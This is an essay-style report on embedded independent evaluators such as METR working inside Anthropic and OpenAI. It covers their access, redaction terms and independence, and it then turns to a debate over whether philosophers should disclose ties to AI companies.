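Anthropic's terms give METR considerable freedom. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

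Inside access let METR make a correction to Anthropic's public report that nobody with only that report could have made. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a less certain private version, which METR could read. In it, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and said that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

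In November METR published its own assessment of the speed-up, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Earlier in the year, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR said that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where the report noted otherwise. Anthropic's reason may be good, but readers of the November assessment have to take more on trust, so they need to know whether METR is competent and independent.

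Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company and has only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it. Gyges wrote in September, after Anthropic had promised the access but before it announced the details. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges points out that an auditor who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have a conflict of interest.

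METR's criticism of the August report suggests that these ties haven't silenced it, though evaluators still lack legal authority. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have legal powers and a bank can't make them leave. An evaluator who needs a company's permission may hesitate to publish something that could end the arrangement. A law guaranteeing access would reduce this pressure.

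Access also needs to fit what is being checked. These evaluators mainly assess the risks of powerful models, which is very different from checking whether a loan recommendation is fair. To check that, someone with similar access could examine the operator's contracts, the rewards it used in training and the revenue figures its managers saw. The redaction terms would matter even more, because a company can easily call a referral contract confidential. As with disclosure to users, confidentiality could justify removing the exact price but not the fact that a lender pays for referrals.

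In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, says that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. If a second evaluator can repeat a test and get the same result, the public has less need to trust the first.

### Should philosophers disclose their ties to AI companies?

Much of the debate over trustworthy AI comes from researchers who may have ties to the industry. In mid-2026 the philosophers of science Craig Callender and Cailin O'Connor published an open letter asking philosophy journals to require authors to disclose such ties. Leiter Reports' *An open letter calling for disclosures of conflicts of interest* (2026) reproduces much of it. The letter covers both financial interests, such as jobs, paid consulting, grants and investments, and non-financial ones, such as unpaid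 consulting, access to a company's models and close personal relationships with its employees.

The letter had more than 200 signatures by 12 July, according to 许 (2026) in *哲学家呼吁学科期刊披露作者行业利益关系*, a report in *China Science Daily*. It suggests a standard checklist for authors, disclosures added to past papers, and corrections or retractions where authors fail to disclose. Some journals already have disclosure rules. For instance, Philosophy of Science's *Publishing ethics* requires every author to declare competing interests.

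O'Connor and Callender (2026), in *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up*, draw on the history of the tobacco industry. A company can fund honest research on questions that suit it, instead of paying anyone to write falsehoods. A soft-drink maker, for example, can support work on exercise and so draw attention away from sugar. An AI company could likewise fund philosophers who ask how users should learn to trust assistants, and leave others to find money for work on whether assistants should carry ads.

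Kumar (2026), in *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, accepts the case for disclosure because readers can assess a philosopher's argument but can't see why the author chose that question or gave an objection only two sentences. Kumar thinks the letter goes too far on personal relationships, past papers and retractions, and worries that disclosure will lead to informal punishment or bans. In replies to O'Connor and Callender's post, Daniel Greco, a philosopher who does contract work for an AI company, also supported disclosure but asked what might come next. Callender answered that the letter was only a request for transparency, though he thinks cutting ties is sometimes right, as with tobacco.

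Kumar mainly objects that industry money isn't the largest source of bias. Most work in AI ethics criticises AI, and Kumar argues that journals and funders reward such criticism, and that academics have their own reasons to resent a technology that disrupts their teaching and may lower their status. If so, a few industry-funded enthusiasts would make the literature more balanced. Callender replies that even a small amount of biased work can have great influence, since a handful of scientists did much to spread doubt about climate change.

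Neither argument settles how biased philosophy is, but the case for disclosure doesn't depend on the answer. If foundations and career incentives also distort research, that is a reason to disclose more kinds of funding. Kumar does so at the end of the essay, naming the research consortium and the foundation that supported it. Patrick Lin, another philosopher who replied to the post, argues that few academics could list everyone who has paid for their conference travel over 20 years, and that a demand for every detail could discourage people from submitting papers. Journals could limit the burden by asking only for recent ties that bear on the paper's subject.

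Disclosure may not make readers discount a biased argument by the right amount, just as it didn't for people who got advice about coin jars from advisers with a conflict of interest, but it can help readers know what to look for. Everyone who wrote *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* and *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* worked at Google, which makes an assistant and earns most of its money from advertising. Both papers state this affiliation on the first page. Both acknowledge that commercial pressure can work against users, but neither recommends limits on how an assistant may earn money. That doesn't show that Google influenced them, but it gives readers a reason to look elsewhere for the case for such limits.
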